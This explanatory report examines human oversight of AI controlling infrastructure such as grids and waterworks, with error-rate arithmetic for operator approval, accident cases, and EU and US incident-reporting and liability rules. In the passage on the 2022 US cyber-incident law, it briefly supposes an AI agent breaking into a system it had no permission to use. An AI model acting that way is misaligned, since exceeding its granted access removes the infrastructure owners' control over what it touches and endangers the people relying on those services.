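Human approval can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and an operator catches 80% of those errors but rejects 2% of the good decisions. The error rate then rises from 1% to 2.2%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the same operator reduces the error rate to 3.8%.

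The operator may still be worth having in the first case if approving a bad decision is much worse than rejecting a good one. If it were a hundred times worse, the operator would cut the total harm by almost 80%. But this calculation assumes that the operator catches errors as reliably as before, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that operators get worse at this as the AI improves.

A human in the loop is a useful but insufficient safeguard. It works best when the person has time, independent information, recent practice and permission to say no. The ENEOS operators who phoned a manager before switching off their AI had time but were unsure whether they had the other three.

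### The case for more automation

Supporters of automation can point to accidents in which the automated instruction was correct. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew's collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other aircraft was descending on its own system's instructions. They collided, and 71 people died. Pilots now have to follow the system when it conflicts with a controller.

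The joint task force on the 2003 North American blackout found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider collapse. FirstEnergy's operators did not try, partly because they didn't know how serious the situation was, and the company had no automatic system to do it. Fast automation with reliable measurements might have limited the blackout, which affected 50 million people, to part of Ohio.

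Refusing AI also carries risks, because plants will still lose experienced operators to retirement and attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four roundtables, recommends AI-enabled defences for operational technology to Congress and the administration. The coalition represents companies that sell security products, but its claim that attackers are moving faster than traditional defences fits the evidence from 2026.

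This is a strong case for automation that does one well-understood job. A collision-avoidance system has a narrow purpose, fixed rules and decades of testing behind it, while a general-purpose agent has none of these, and its supplier may replace the model several times a year. The benefits of automatic load-shedding are weak evidence that an agent should run a substation, but they suggest that a regulator should compare AI with the accidents people actually have, not with perfect human judgement.

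In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. A plant owner could likewise compare track records, leaving a decision to ordinary automation where it has done better and requiring human approval where experienced staff have.

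### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires testing, documentation and human oversight for AI it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

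None of those requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then.

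Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new copies of the same model. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A privately owned waterworks could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk rules.

The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's preamble says that AI intended solely for efficiency or convenience has no safety function. An AI that fills a town's water tank as cheaply as possible would not qualify on the basis of its purpose, but it might qualify because its failure could leave the town without water.

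Even that is uncertain, because the original Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems the infrastructure can function without, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the rules would cover an AI that monitors the pressure but perhaps not one that runs the pumps, which would be odd because the AI running the pumps can do more harm directly.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins, providers have 15 days to report, but only ten if someone may have died and two if infrastructure is disrupted. They can send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate.

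The word "irreversible" fits infrastructure badly. Engineers eventually reverse almost every blackout, so a week without power might not meet the test unless it also killed people or damaged property. The start date of the reporting duty is also unclear. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the article on reporting, so in practice providers probably have nothing to report under that article until December 2027.

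Developers of the largest general-purpose models got no such delay, as the National Law Review notes, so for now Europe's AI incident rules apply to them but mostly not to companies that sell AI controllers to plants. Besides the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruption, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

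### What US law requires

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in infrastructure. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, so neither requires a utility to report a dangerous error it discovers.

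Other rules apply to the utility whether or not it uses AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which federal regulators approve. The standards cover computer security, operator certification, backup control centres and restoration plans. Utilities must also report major disturbances to the Department of Energy, some within an hour. These rules help protect against an AI failure, but they mostly leave out local distribution lines, and none seems to set specific limits on what an AI may control.

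The rules for water systems are much weaker. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated equipment, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must review both every five years. About four-fifths of US community water systems are small enough to be exempt, although they serve a small share of the population. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction within months after several states and water associations sued.

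A 2022 law directs CISA to make infrastructure companies report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law defines an incident as something that jeopardises a computer system or its data "without lawful authority", which seems to exclude mistakes an AI makes while doing its assigned job. The definition might cover an AI agent breaking into a system it had no permission to use.

### Who is responsible for a shared failure

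Suppose a developer updates an AI model and the new version misreads some tank sensors. A vendor puts the update into its water-control product without testing it properly. The waterworks has switched off its low-level alarm because it kept sounding for no reason. One morning the tank runs dry, and each of the three can truthfully say that the town would still have had water if one of the others had done its job.

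CISA and its partners advise owners to settle in advance who is responsible for what. Their guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Owners should negotiate contracts that make vendors disclose how their products use AI, report signs that it gives improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. A large power company can probably insist on such terms, but a small town may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

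The EU AI Act divides the duties more formally. If the control product is high-risk, the vendor that sells it under its own name is normally the provider, responsible for its design, testing and incident reports. The waterworks is the deployer and must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, keep logs and tell the vendor about serious incidents. A waterworks that substantially modifies the product becomes the provider itself.

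The model's developer has to give the vendor the information and technical access the vendor needs, under a written agreement. In 2026, the European Union added fines for companies that fail to cooperate in this way. The fines should make it harder for a developer to withhold what investigators need, but they won't apply to high-risk systems until the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

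A revised EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. To get compensation, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then sort out their shares. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a shop's lost sales during an outage.

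In the United States, liability for an outage depends on state law and the contracts between the companies. Delta Air Lines, for example, sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, blaming an untested update for about $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike answered that other airlines had recovered faster and that Delta's own decisions had prolonged the disruption. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of the lawsuit proceed, including a claim of gross negligence. The companies could both be right, since Delta's decisions could have prolonged an outage that the update started.
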